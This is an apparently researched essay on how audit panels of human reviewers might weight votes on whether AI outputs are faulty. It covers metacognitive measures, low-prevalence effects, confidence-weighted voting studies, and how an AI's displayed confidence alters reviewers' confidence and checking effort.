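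Confidence seems to behave similarly. In *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation*, 75 people got a cue before each trial indicating how likely a target was. Their average c was −0.02 after a high-probability cue and 0.69 after a low-probability one. The cues also shifted their confidence, but d' and metacognitive sensitivity stayed about the same.

If this holds for audits, d' and meta-d' from a half-faulty test set will carry over to a pool with few faults, but the criterion and the confidence lines will not. For example, a reviewer with a d' of 1 might have a c of 0 on the test set and 0.7 in her real work, a shift about as large as the one between the two cues. Based on the test set, her "faulty" and "sound" votes would each get a weight of 0.81. In the real pool, her "faulty" vote should get 1.30 and her "sound" vote 0.42. A panel that used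 the test weights would underweight the rare "faulty" votes that matter most.

The direction of the shift is harder to predict than these experiments suggest, because most of them involved searching a picture for an object. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which people instead sorted items into categories. Participants who weren't told whether they were right began to include more items in a category when it became rare. Reviewing a claim is at least partly sorting, and reviewers seldom learn whether they were right, so rare faults might lead them to call more sound outputs faulty. It is safest to estimate c from test items with the same proportion of faulty outputs as the real work, and to use the half-faulty set only for d' and meta-d'.

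Reviewers may also pay less attention when faults are rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets among their 60 participants to mind wandering. A reviewer who misses a fault this way never properly examined the evidence, so we learn little from the miss about how well she would have judged it.

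Test items can help here because they make faults more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people look for a letter that appeared on 10% of 250 displays. Mixing in 50 extra displays that all contained the letter raised the share to 25%, and people then found the letter more often on the original displays. In a later experiment with two possible targets, detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the target that appeared in most of the extra displays, but by only three points for the other, which could have been chance. Test items should therefore cover the kinds of fault that matter.

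Airports already use this method. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies screeners when they have spotted one. Feedback motivates people, and in Becker and colleagues' experiments those who received it found more targets overall. But it has drawbacks for measurement. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial enlarged the criterion shift, and Guggenmos found slightly lower reliability for M-ratio in studies that gave feedback. Feedback also reveals which items were tests. An auditor can avoid most of these problems by withholding feedback until the end of a measurement period.

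### Test items that reviewers recognise

If reviewers can spot the test items, they can take more care over them than over the rest of their work. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that when a large batch contains only a few test items, workers can cooperate to identify them and concentrate on those. Workers also notice repeats when the pool of test items is small. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which concerns people who label data for language models, also notes that such tests are vulnerable to collusion.

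Some workers can spot test items without comparing notes. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) describes a test with 26 workers who had behaved suspiciously in earlier studies. Some responded so systematically that the paper advises making sure a file's metadata does not reveal the expected answer. In an audit, an old date, a missing case number or an unusual writing style might give away a planted error. If reviewers normally see the AI's confidence, a test item without it would also stand out. Varying that number across test items also helps measure how much it influences reviewers.

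This evidence comes from paid crowd workers, who may lose money if they fail a test. Salaried specialists have less reason to cheat, but they talk to one another and remember unusual cases. It is unclear how much recognizing test items would change a reviewer's M-ratio. Extra care on those items would raise d' above its value in ordinary work, and a reviewer who suspects a test might also rate her confidence differently. An auditor can check for both effects by comparing the time spent and the ratings given on test items with those on similar ordinary outputs.

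The video study also used one set of test items to filter submissions, rejecting 38.8% of them, and a separate set to check the accuracy of those that remained. Participants passed 97.5% of the questions in the second set. An audit panel could divide its test items in the same way, using one set to estimate the weights and the other to test whether the weighted verdicts are more accurate than a simple majority.

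## Whether weighted votes beat a simple majority

No published study appears to have weighted human reviewers of AI outputs by meta-d', M-ratio or type-2 AUC. The available evidence comes from groups of people who judged coloured discs, faint patterns and quiz questions, and from AI systems that classify images. Some of these experiments compare confidence weighting with a simple majority. Others show when confidence improves a group's decisions and when it misleads the group.

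### Groups of three

Meyen and colleagues tested the confidence-weighted majority vote on 21 students in seven groups of three. In each of 12 trials, every student watched a rapid stream of 11 to 13 red and blue discs. The discs came from either a fair coin or a biased one that produced 60% red. Students decided which coin it was and stated their confidence, from 50% to 100%. The three members of a group saw different streams from the same coin, so their evidence was independent. Each group then discussed the question and agreed on an answer. Separately, the researchers combined the members' private answers by formula.

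| Method | Share of trials with the best answer |
|---|---|
| Group discussion | 76.2% |
| Confidence-weighted majority vote | 76.2% |
| Simple majority | 66.7% |

The weighted vote found the best answer in 64 of the 84 trials and the simple majority in 56, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). But an audit panel should not expect such a large gain, because Meyen and colleagues designed half of the trials to make the two rules disagree. In those trials, one member's stream of discs favoured one coin fairly strongly, while the other two members' streams favoured the other coin more weakly. If every student had answered ideally, the weighted vote would have found the best answer in all 84 trials and the simple majority in only half of them. The "best" answer was the one that the combined discs favoured, and in one type of trial it had only a 54% chance of being true.

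The two rules disagree much less often when nobody selects the cases. On the earlier panel of three ideal reviewers with a d' of 1 and two confidence levels, a confident reviewer disagrees with two hesitant ones on only 8% of outputs and is right in 65% of those cases. Weighting therefore gained only 2.5 percentage points there. An auditor would need about 1,050 test items, each judged by all three reviewers, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain this small at the 5% significance level.

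The students' confidence ratings were also unusually good, with an average correlation of 0.73 with the confidence an ideal observer would have stated, although students were overconfident about hard streams and underconfident about easy ones. Meyen and colleagues contrast this with Klein and Epley's study of lie detection, in which people rated their confidence on a nine-point verbal scale and were poorly calibrated. In that study, groups that talked still beat a simple majority, so discussion may convey something that ratings miss.

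Discussion can also bring out facts that reviewers' votes don't show. In an example from Meyen and colleagues, three people all know the same two pieces of evidence against a suspect, and each also knows a different piece in the suspect's favour. Each would privately vote "guilty", so any weighting of their votes gives that verdict. If they talk, they may discover that the evidence favours the suspect by three to two. The same could happen with reviewers who have each found a different passage in a guideline.

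The student groups seemed to weight their members more equally than the formula does. Raising each weight to the power of 0.67 fit their answers best, where an exponent of 1 gives the full confidence weights and an exponent of 0 gives a simple majority. With an exponent of 0.67, Ada would still outvote Ben and Carla on the hospital's treatment claim, but her margin would shrink from 1.22 to 0.27. The evidence for this more equal weighting is weak, because a model with the full weights fit the groups' answers about equally well once Meyen and colleagues allowed for its greater simplicity.

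### When two people disagree

A panel of two has no majority when its members disagree, so their confidence matters more. Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami (2016), in *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition*, studied 16 pairs of men who judged which of two brief displays contained a patch with higher contrast. The computer adjusted the contrast to keep everyone's accuracy near 71%. Each man bet between 20p and £1 on his answer and saw his partner's answer and bet, and then the two agreed on a joint answer.

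Pairs with a higher average type-2 AUC gained more accuracy by deciding together (r = 0.59). Since everyone was about equally accurate, this is good evidence that type-2 sensitivity itself can help a group. With only 16 pairs, though, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.13 and 0.84.

In the study by Pescetelli and colleagues, whichever partner bet more on a trial had more influence on the pair's joint answer. The pairs did not give more influence to the partner with better insight. A partner who had earned more money over the session, a sign that he placed his bets well, did not gain influence, and if anything lost some as the session went on.

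A formula could do better if it knew whose confidence to trust. Suppose two reviewers each have a d' of 1 and a c of 0, so they disagree on 43% of outputs. They use the higher of two confidence ratings equally often, but her ratings are informative (meta-d' = 1) and his are not (meta-d' = 0). The panel could settle disagreements in three ways:

| Rule for disagreements | Disagreements settled correctly | Accuracy on all outputs |
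|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 50% | 69% |
| Follow the more confident reviewer, or flip a coin if their ratings match | 56% | 72% |
| Follow her when she is confident and him when she is not | 61% | 74% |

If a reviewer's confidence doesn't track his accuracy, the best rule ignores his confidence but still uses his vote. In an earlier example, one reviewer with perfect insight into her own accuracy raised the accuracy of a panel of three by only half a percentage point, because two colleagues who agree usually outweigh her. Type-2 measures, which measure how well confidence tracks accuracy, may therefore be most useful for panels of two, if the auditor can estimate them well enough.

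Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, examined pairs whose members differ in ability. They compare two models of how a pair combines its evidence. Let s₁ and s₂ be the members' sensitivities, which are proportional to d'. If each member expresses evidence relative to their own noise, and the pair simply adds these numbers, the pair's sensitivity is

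(s₁ + s₂) / √2

If the pair also knows how reliable each member is, its sensitivity can reach

√(s₁² + s₂²)

If two members have sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, the first formula gives the pair a sensitivity of 1.77, which is worse than the better member alone, while the second gives 2.06. Under the first formula, the pair does worse than its stronger member whenever the weaker member has less than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity. This happens because the pair adds up x, each person's position on the evidence scale, when it should add up d'·x. The pair doesn't know each member's type-1 sensitivity (d'), which is much easier to measure than meta-d'.

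In their first experiment, Bahrami and colleagues added visual noise to the display of the less sensitive member of each pair. Fifteen pairs settled their disagreements by talking, and they did worse than their better member alone, even though the screen showed after every trial who had been right. In another 15 pairs, the members could not talk but saw each other's confidence on a five-step scale. These pairs did about as well as their better member.

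In the second experiment, both members had equally clear displays. Pairs who only talked did best, clearly beating their better member. Pairs who also shared ratings gained less, and the gain from sharing only ratings was not statistically significant. These results suggest collecting private ratings when a panel combines a specialist with a novice, and allowing discussion when its members are about equally able.

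Massoni and Roux (2017), in *Optimal group decision*, argue that unequal groups do badly because people can combine their information well only if they know how precise it is. In two further experiments with pairs, they predicted a group's performance better when they took into account its members' confidence in their own precision. A weaker member may therefore do little harm unless she overestimates herself, in which case she can pull the group towards her mistakes.

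Almost all of these tasks involved brief images on a screen. *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) extends this research to pairs of people operating robots remotely and examines the rule of following the more confident person.

### A survival task where weighting did not help

*Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation* (Hamada, Nakayama and Saiki, 2020) used a task that requires more knowledge and reasoning. In it, 119 students imagined that they had crash-landed on the moon and ranked 15 items, such as water and matches, by their value for survival. They also rated their confidence in each rank from 1 to 5. They then discussed the problem in 25 groups of four or five, and each group agreed on a joint ranking. A ranking's error score is its total distance from one made by NASA experts, so lower is better.

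| Ranking | Average error |
|---|---|
| Individual students | 47.0 |
| Group members combined with equal weights | 40.0 |
| Group members combined with confidence weights | 41.1 |
| Group discussion | 36.9 |

Combining rankings helped, but weighting them by confidence didn't improve them further. The small difference between the weighted and unweighted rankings could easily be due to chance. Discussion did better than both, but that could easily be chance too.

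Hamada and colleagues blame the small size of the groups. They drew simulated groups of up to 50 from the same students and found that confidence weighting gained an advantage as groups grew. This seems to contradict Marshall, Brown and Radford, who expected weighting to help small groups most, but their argument assumes that the weights reflect real differences in accuracy. If the weights are noisy, one confidently wrong person can decide a small group's answer, while a large group has other confident members to balance that person.

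Confidence was a poor guide in this task. In the best-fitting statistical model, it did not significantly predict how far a student's rank was from the experts' rank. The formula also weighted confidence heavily, giving a rating of 5 about 55 times the weight of a rating of 1, whereas log-odds weights give a vote at 95% confidence about 15 times the weight of one at 55%. The null result is therefore a good reason to check whether confidence is informative before using it, but it is weaker evidence about a panel that has checked.

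### Outputs that mislead most reviewers

Sometimes the most confident people are wrong because the question is misleading. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, included such questions in two experiments, each with 40 pairs of students. In one, students judged which of two irregular lines was longer. In the other, they judged whether geography statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida" were true or false. Lima is slightly east of Miami, but most people picture South America directly below North America.

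On the misleading geography statements, students were right only 34% of the time but reported about 80% confidence. They were also more confident when wrong than when right, the reverse of the pattern on ordinary statements. A reviewer can therefore have good type-2 sensitivity on most outputs but be more confident when wrong on a misleading minority.

Koriat simulated a rule that follows the more confident member of each pair. Across both experiments, this rule improved accuracy on ordinary items but reduced it from 33.8% to 30.8% on misleading ones. Over all items, the more confident member was right 61.8% of the time and the less confident member 60.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, Koriat chose an unusually large share of misleading items, so the rule would probably do better on a typical set of questions.

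Discussion had even stronger effects. In the geography experiment, it raised accuracy on ordinary statements from 79% to 89% and lowered it on misleading ones from 34% to 21%. It also made the students more confident in their joint answers, including the wrong ones. When they later answered the misleading statements alone, they did worse than before the discussion.

Koriat explains this by supposing that people draw small samples from a shared pool of clues, and feel confident when the clues they draw point the same way. If most of the pool points to the wrong answer, people will tend to be more confident when they are wrong, and talking will mainly uncover more misleading clues. A fluent AI answer that repeats a common misconception could give reviewers such a pool.

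This problem affects simple majorities too. If three independent reviewers are each right 34% of the time on misleading outputs, a simple majority is right only 27% of the time. If they give high confidence to 40% of their correct votes and 50% of their incorrect ones, and one high-confidence vote outweighs two low-confidence votes, a weighted vote is also right about 27% of the time. Raising the share of incorrect votes given high confidence to 60% lowers the weighted vote's accuracy to 25%. Both rules therefore do badly when most reviewers are misled, and weighting is noticeably less accurate than a simple majority only if confidence is strongly misleading.

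Confidence can help even on misleading questions if a few people know the answer. Zhang, Jahani and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 89 people who judged whether the largest city in each US state is its capital in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*. A simple majority was wrong on 24 of the 50 states. A rule based on confidence was apparently wrong on only 11, though the paper lists one more error count than it has methods, so it is slightly uncertain which count belongs to which method. People who know that Springfield is the capital of Illinois are likely to be surer than those who guess Chicago. By contrast, probably very few people knew the answers to Koriat's geography questions.

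Zhang and colleagues propose a rule that needs no test items and was wrong on only two states. Each person states the probability that a claim is true and predicts the average probability that others will state. The rule chooses the side whose members better predicted that average. In their example, two people vote "false" and predict an average of 55%, while four vote "true" and predict 75%. The actual average is 60%, which is closer to 55%, so the rule chooses "false" despite the majority.

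The rule works because people who know a surprising fact often also know that others will get it wrong. A specialist who recognises a common misconception in an AI output might likewise predict that other reviewers will miss it. But the proof concerns large groups, and it assumes that people who are more accurate about the question are also better at predicting others' answers. On a panel of three, the verdict would depend on comparing one dissenter's prediction with the average of the other two, so chance would affect it much more.

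Koriat also describes Trouche and colleagues' finding that good arguments can overcome confidence when a reasoning problem has a demonstrable answer. Checking an AI's claim against a guideline often has such an answer, because a reviewer can point to the relevant passage. Discussion may therefore be less dangerous for those outputs than it was for Koriat's geography statements. An auditor can check this by including outputs known to be misleading among the test items and looking at the results for those outputs separately.

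### Weights that need less data

Meta-d' is only one way to decide how much a vote should count, and several alternatives are easier to estimate.

| Method | What the panel needs | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Votes | Reviewers are about equally accurate |
| Accuracy weights | Votes and test items | Accuracy on test items carries over to real work |
| Dawid and Skene's weights | Many outputs with several votes each | Reviewers make independent errors and are usually right |
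| Cooke's weights | Probability ranges and questions with known answers | Experts who do well on those questions also do well on others |
| Recalibrated confidence | Votes, confidence and test items | A rating means the same in tests and in real work |

Koriat cites a review by Armstrong that found sophisticated rules for combining judgments are generally no more accurate than simple averaging, which gives every judgment equal weight. Equal weights cannot overfit because they are not estimated from data. They work worst when reviewers differ greatly in ability.

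Accuracy weights use the log odds of each reviewer's score on test items. They need far fewer items than type-2 measures, but they can still be inaccurate if the test is very short. A reviewer who is right 75% of the time has about a 2% chance of scoring at least 19 out of 20, which would let her outvote two colleagues who each scored 75%. With 100 items, her chance of scoring at least 95% is negligible.

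Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?*, tested a version of this method on paid online workers who labelled text. They estimated each worker's errors from examples with known labels and weighted the votes accordingly. On other examples, the weighted votes were more accurate than simple voting by about four percentage points in one task and three in another. Online workers vary a lot in skill and effort, so a panel of trained reviewers would probably gain less.

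Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates without knowing any correct answers. A common version starts by treating the majority verdict on each output as true and calculating every reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is faulty, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

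This is possible because accurate reviewers agree with one another more often. If two reviewers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, whichever kind of output they see, and their errors are independent, they agree on this share of outputs:

[1 + (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)] / 2

Suppose two reviewers agree on 68% of outputs, and each agrees with a third reviewer on 56%. If all three do better than chance, the first two must each be right 80% of the time and the third 60%.

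The method needs many votes because the agreement rate from 100 shared outputs has a standard error of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between 56% and the 50% expected by chance. Shared mistakes, which misleading outputs produce, are a more serious problem because they raise the accuracy estimate. If the first two reviewers made more of the same errors and agreed on 80% of outputs, the formula would put their accuracy at 89% even though it was still 80%.

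Results on real data are mixed. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared 17 algorithms for inferring correct answers from workers' responses, including Dawid and Skene's, and found that none was consistently the best across its datasets. Dawid and Skene's method is attractive for an audit mainly because it can use thousands of ordinary outputs that nobody has checked.

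Roger Cooke's Classical Model is designed for experts who estimate uncertain quantities, such as the failure rate of a machine part. The experts give ranges for these quantities and for some others whose true values the organisers know. Each expert's weight depends on whether the true values fall inside their ranges as often as they should, and on how narrow the ranges are. An expert who gives very wide ranges resembles Ben, who is well calibrated but tells the panel little. The method would need adapting for votes of "faulty" or "sound".

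Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 applied studies. Cooke's weights did better in 32 studies when tested on the same questions used to set them. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, Cooke's weights did better in 26 studies on a measure that combines calibration with precision. Calibration alone was worse than with equal weights, so the advantage came from more precise answers. The drop from 32 studies to 26 shows that testing weights on the questions used to set them can overstate their advantage.

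The strongest alternative to meta-d' is probably recalibrated confidence, because it uses much of the same information. Ada is right 82% of the time when she reports 95% confidence and 67% of the time when she reports 85%, so recalibration gives those votes weights of 1.50 and 0.69. If her confidence were uninformative, both ratings would have the same accuracy and therefore the same weight. The gap between the weights thus reflects her type-2 sensitivity without requiring a meta-d' fit.

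Unlike the weights based on meta-d', these weights do not distinguish "faulty" votes from "sound" ones. Recalibrating the two kinds of vote separately would fix that, but it would divide the reviewer's test items into smaller groups, and the smooth curve behind meta-d' could help when counts are small.

Panels can also recalibrate everyone with the same curve, which requires much less data per person. Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014) did this with forecasts of future events in *Forecast aggregation via recalibration*, correcting each person's stated probabilities and then averaging the log odds. Using one curve for everyone reduced the squared error by 26.7% compared with simple averaging, and letting the curve vary between people increased the reduction only to 28.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting errors that people had in common. Reviewers may differ from one another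 more than forecasters do, but a shared curve is a sensible first step before estimating individual type-2 scores.

A panel can also use reviewers' knowledge of their own limits without asking them to rate their confidence. In *Making a Wiser Crowd* (2018), groups were more accurate when their members chose which questions to answer than when they had to answer all of them. Letting reviewers skip outputs works like a crude confidence weight, since each vote counts either fully or not at all. It takes almost no extra effort, but some outputs might receive too few votes, and a reviewer who is confidently wrong would still vote.

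### Using meta-d' to choose between AI models

The closest example of weighting directly by meta-d' involves AI models instead of people. *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection* (Trinh, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides which of two image classifiers to trust on each picture. Its inputs are each model's confidence in its current answer and each model's recent meta-d'. A contextual bandit, a type of learning algorithm, chooses a model and adjusts its future choices based on whether the answer was right.

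The system calculates meta-d' from the first 100 pictures, then updates it every 50 pictures using the latest 100. It can therefore adjust if one model does worse on a new kind of picture. In one pairing, a model's meta-d' dropped partway through the test, and the system shifted towards the other model.

After 1,000 pictures, the results for four pairs of models were:

| Pair | Better model alone | Combined system |
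|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and ViT | 62.4% | 65.9% |
| AlexNet and GoogleNet | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| EfficientNet and ViT | 66.4% | 67.8% |
| EfficientNet and GoogleNet | 54.8% | 57.3% |

The gains were larger after 300 pictures, about four to eight percentage points, but at 700 pictures one pair did slightly worse than its better member. Trinh and colleagues attribute such failures to models that make the same mistakes. They also tested newer models that work with both images and text, which were already so accurate that combining them added only one percentage point for one pair and 0.1 for the other after 4,000 pictures.

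These results don't show how much meta-d' contributed, because the main comparisons are only with the better single model. A system that used only the two confidence scores, or each model's recent accuracy, might have done just as well. The meta-d' estimates may also be unreliable. The standard measure is designed for tasks with two possible answers, but the pictures in the main test came from ten categories. In the most accurate pair, the better model was right 98.4% of the time, so a window of 100 pictures would contain only one or two of its errors.

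The system also learns the correct answer after every picture, which a panel of reviewers cannot do. An auditor who knew the true status of each output that quickly would not need a vote. An audit could update its weights only from test items, so a reviewer's 100 most recent results might span weeks or months, and her confidence could change in that time.

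## How the AI's stated confidence changes a reviewer's confidence

The AI is one likely cause of a change in a reviewer's confidence. If the review screen shows how confident the AI is that each output is faulty, a reviewer sees hundreds of its ratings alongside her own. People who work together tend to end up stating similar levels of confidence, which psychologists call confidence alignment. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's confidence also aligns with an AI's.

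### Working with an AI that is 80% confident

Li and colleagues recruited 270 people online and asked them to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age, occupation and weekly working hours. They answered with a slider, moving it further from the middle to show more confidence, from 51% to 100%. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants were right about 64% of the time.

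In the middle stage, participants stated their own prediction and confidence on each item before they saw the AI's. The AI's confidence could therefore have influenced these ratings only through earlier items.

Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's, which was 80.4%. The gap shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when people began working with the AI. It widened a little after the AI was gone but stayed 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Participants' accuracy did not change between stages.

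Half of the participants learned after every prediction whether they had been right, and they aligned less:

| | Reduction in the gap with the AI | Reduction after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Feedback after every prediction | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

Reviewers seldom learn the truth about an output, so their situation is closer to the first row. The AI's role made no detectable difference. It advised some participants and made the decisions for others, who only watched. For the rest, the computer used the more confident answer, whether the person's or the AI's.

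The experiment had no group that made all 120 predictions without an AI, so practice could explain some of the change. But the gap narrowed at the stage where the AI's ratings appeared, which suggests that practice was not the only cause. A stronger test would randomly assign people to AIs with different average confidence and check whether their own confidence moved in different directions.

Aligning with the AI's confidence made calibration worse for most participants. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it made them more overconfident. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards it reduced their overconfidence. The other 44 were underconfident, and some alignment improved their calibration too. Li and colleagues point out that a less confident AI might improve most people's calibration.

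Confidence also became a poorer guide to who was better at the task. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident (r = 0.17), but the correlation fell to 0.06 when they worked with the AI and 0.03 afterwards. Weighting votes by stated confidence gives better reviewers more influence only if they are also more confident. But the correlation was weak to begin with, so its decline could be due to chance.

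When the more confident party's answer won, participants with worse calibration had less accurate joint decisions (r = −0.43). Miscalibration may have harmed these confidence-weighted decisions, but the correlation might mostly reflect participants' poor predictions, because people who predict badly are also likely to be badly calibrated.

Participants who received the AI's advice rated their confidence before and after seeing its answer. Their average confidence was 7.9 percentage points from the AI's before and 3.0 points from it afterwards. They may have copied the AI's confidence, but sensible use of its advice would produce a similar shift. Suppose a person is 70% confident, the AI is 80% confident, and both are well calibrated and make independent errors. If they agree, the person should become 90% confident. If they disagree, the person should adopt the AI's answer with 63% confidence.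 Participants initially agreed with the AI on about 69% of predictions, and at that rate the person's average confidence would be 82%, close to the AI's.

Li and colleagues measured average confidence and calibration, but not type-2 sensitivity. Their results therefore don't show whether participants became better or worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. That depends on how the AI affects a reviewer, and there are at least three possibilities:

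| Change in the reviewer | Effect on d' | Effect on meta-d' | Effect on weights from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She states higher or lower confidence on every vote | None | Almost none | Too large or too small on every vote |
| She copies the AI's confidence on each output | None, unless she also copies its verdict | Can rise or fall, because it reflects the AI's evidence | Partly repeat the AI's confidence |
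| She checks less carefully when the AI is confident | Falls on those outputs | Usually falls on those outputs | Too large on those outputs, unless she lowers her confidence |

### A general shift in confidence

Suppose a reviewer is right 64% of the time, as Li and colleagues' participants were. Her votes should then have an average weight of about ln(0.64/0.36) = 0.58. Working alone, she states 72% confidence, which gives her votes a weight of 0.94. After some weeks with the AI she states 80%, and the weight rises to 1.39. She is no better at finding faults than before, but her votes now have more than twice the weight they should.

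This kind of shift has little effect on meta-d', just as Ada's meta-d' would stay the same if she lowered both her percentages. In real data, meta-d' is only approximately free of response bias, although Maniscalco and Lau describe it as bias-free. Rahnev found that most measures of metacognition depend weakly on how readily people state high confidence, and Servajean and Servajean note that recent work has challenged the claim that M-ratio is independent of such biases.

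The correct vote weights can still change, because they also depend on the reviewer's confidence lines. Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 1 and a c of 0, and working with a confident AI moves her confidence lines from ±1 to ±0.5. She will then report high confidence on 66% of her votes instead of 38%.

| Confidence lines | meta-d' | Weight of a high-confidence vote | Weight of a low-confidence vote |
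|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 1 | 1.53 | 0.46 |
| ±0.5 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.24 |

The weights for the reviewer's "high" and "low" confidence votes both fall, because "high" now includes weaker evidence and "low" includes only the weakest. If the panel calculated these weights before she started seeing the AI's confidence, it would overweight all her votes.

Alignment could also make a reviewer's ratings less varied. If most of them end up near 80%, a coarse scale will merge ratings that used to be distinct, and she will start to resemble Ben, who always states 75%. A person's average confidence cannot show whether this has happened.

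### Copying the AI's confidence on each output

Copying can make a reviewer's confidence look informative even if she has examined nothing. Suppose the AI shows 90% confidence that an output is faulty on half of the flagged outputs and 60% on the rest, and is perfectly calibrated. A reviewer votes "faulty" every time. She reports high confidence when the AI shows 90% and low confidence when it shows 60%. Out of 100 outputs, she gets these results:

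| | AI shows 90%, reviewer reports high | AI shows 60%, reviewer reports low |
|---|---|---|
| 75 correct votes | 45 | 30 |
| 25 incorrect votes | 5 | 20 |

She reports high confidence on 60% of her correct votes and 20% of her incorrect ones, which gives a type-2 AUC of 0.70, higher than Ada's 0.60 or Carla's 0.66. But she votes "faulty" on every output, so her d' is zero. She gives the same confidence rating every time the AI states a given level of confidence, so her rating adds no information beyond the AI's.

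The two-term vote weight shows that her apparent insight comes from the AI. The vote term is ln(1/1) = 0. The confidence term is ln(0.60/0.20) = 1.10 for a high rating and ln(0.40/0.80) = −0.69 for a low one. Three quarters of the outputs are faulty, so the base-rate constant is ln 3 = 1.10. The totals are 2.20 for a high rating and 0.41 for a low one, which correspond to probabilities of 90% and 60%, the AI's own numbers.

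This does no harm if the panel has no other access to the AI's confidence. But if the panel also counts the AI as a voter, it uses the same evidence twice. When the AI shows 90% confidence, the total is 3.30 and the panel concludes that the output is 96% likely to be faulty.

The copying reviewer's type-2 AUC depends entirely on the AI. If the AI's ratings were unrelated to whether outputs were faulty, her AUC would be 0.50. If the ratings were reversed, so that outputs rated 90% were faulty 60% of the time and those rated 60% were faulty 90% of the time, it would be 0.30. A change in the AI could therefore be mistaken for a change in the reviewer.

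An auditor would probably notice someone who never votes "sound". It is harder to detect a reviewer who votes on her own evidence and takes only her confidence from the AI. Suppose she has a d' of 1 and a c of 0, and her evidence is independent of the AI's given the output's true status. She reports high confidence if she votes "faulty" and the AI shows 90%, or if she votes "sound" and the AI shows 60%. Otherwise she reports low confidence.

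This reviewer gives high confidence to 65% of her correct votes and 35% of her incorrect ones, so her type-2 AUC is 0.65. Her fitted meta-d' and her M-ratio are both about 1.8, which makes her confidence ratings look nearly twice as good as an ideal reviewer's, even though they use none of her own evidence.

Her ratings help predict which of her votes are right, because they contain the AI's information. They don't show that she has a lasting ability to tell her right votes from her wrong ones. If the screen stopped showing the AI's confidence, her type-2 sensitivity could vanish while her d' stayed the same.

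Cruder copying has the opposite effect. Suppose the same reviewer reports high confidence whenever the AI shows 90%, even when she votes "sound". Her type-2 AUC is then 0.50 overall, with 0.70 for "faulty" votes and 0.30 for "sound" votes. A large gap in AUC between the two kinds of vote could therefore be a sign of copying. People who detect faint patterns show a small gap even without any AI, so a small gap would not be a sign of copying.

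Reviewers can also copy the AI's verdict. If a reviewer has no evidence of her own and votes "faulty" when the AI shows 90% and "sound" when it shows 60%, she has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Her d' is about 1.1, and all of it comes from the AI. She is right on 65 outputs out of 100, ten fewer than if she voted "faulty" every time.

### Less effort when the AI is confident

A reviewer may also check an output less carefully because the AI's stated confidence makes checking seem unnecessary. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with 1,501 people, who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that each statement was true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the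 probability shown was 100% than when it was 50%.

The AI's confidence may not have caused all of that difference, because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be slightly easier for people. A second experiment therefore showed the AI's probability for some statements and hid it for others, in random order. When participants could see the probability, they consulted outside sources on 63% of statements instead of 69%, and spent 44.6 seconds on each statement instead of 48.3.

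Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how often people's own evidence, without the AI's, would have led them to the right answer:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Change in time when people see it | Change in accuracy of their own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −2.7 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | +0.2 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −0.3 points |

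People saved the most time on statements the AI rated as probably true, but their own evidence got clearly worse only on those it rated as probably false, and even there the loss was modest. If a reviewer's accuracy fell by 2.7 points, from 69.1% to 66.4%, her average vote weight would fall from 0.81 to 0.68. The true loss in evidence quality may be larger, because the estimate assumes that time, searches and reported use of sources capture all relevant changes in effort. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%.

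When a reviewer's evidence gets weaker, her d' falls and her meta-d' usually falls with it, so her M-ratio may hardly change. But her vote gets the wrong weight if she doesn't also lower her stated confidence. Participants in the first experiment were often overconfident. Of the statements they called certainly true, 16% were false, and of those they called certainly false, 29% were true. Overconfidence was worst among people who hadn't consulted outside sources. Reviewers who save effort when the AI is confident may therefore also overstate their own confidence.

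However, the participants gave too much weight to their own evidence and nearly the right weight to the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the participants' overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting how they used the AI's would have added only 0.1. An earlier study by Agarwal and others found that professional radiologists gave the AI's assessments too little weight. The pure copying in the examples above is probably rare, especially among specialists.

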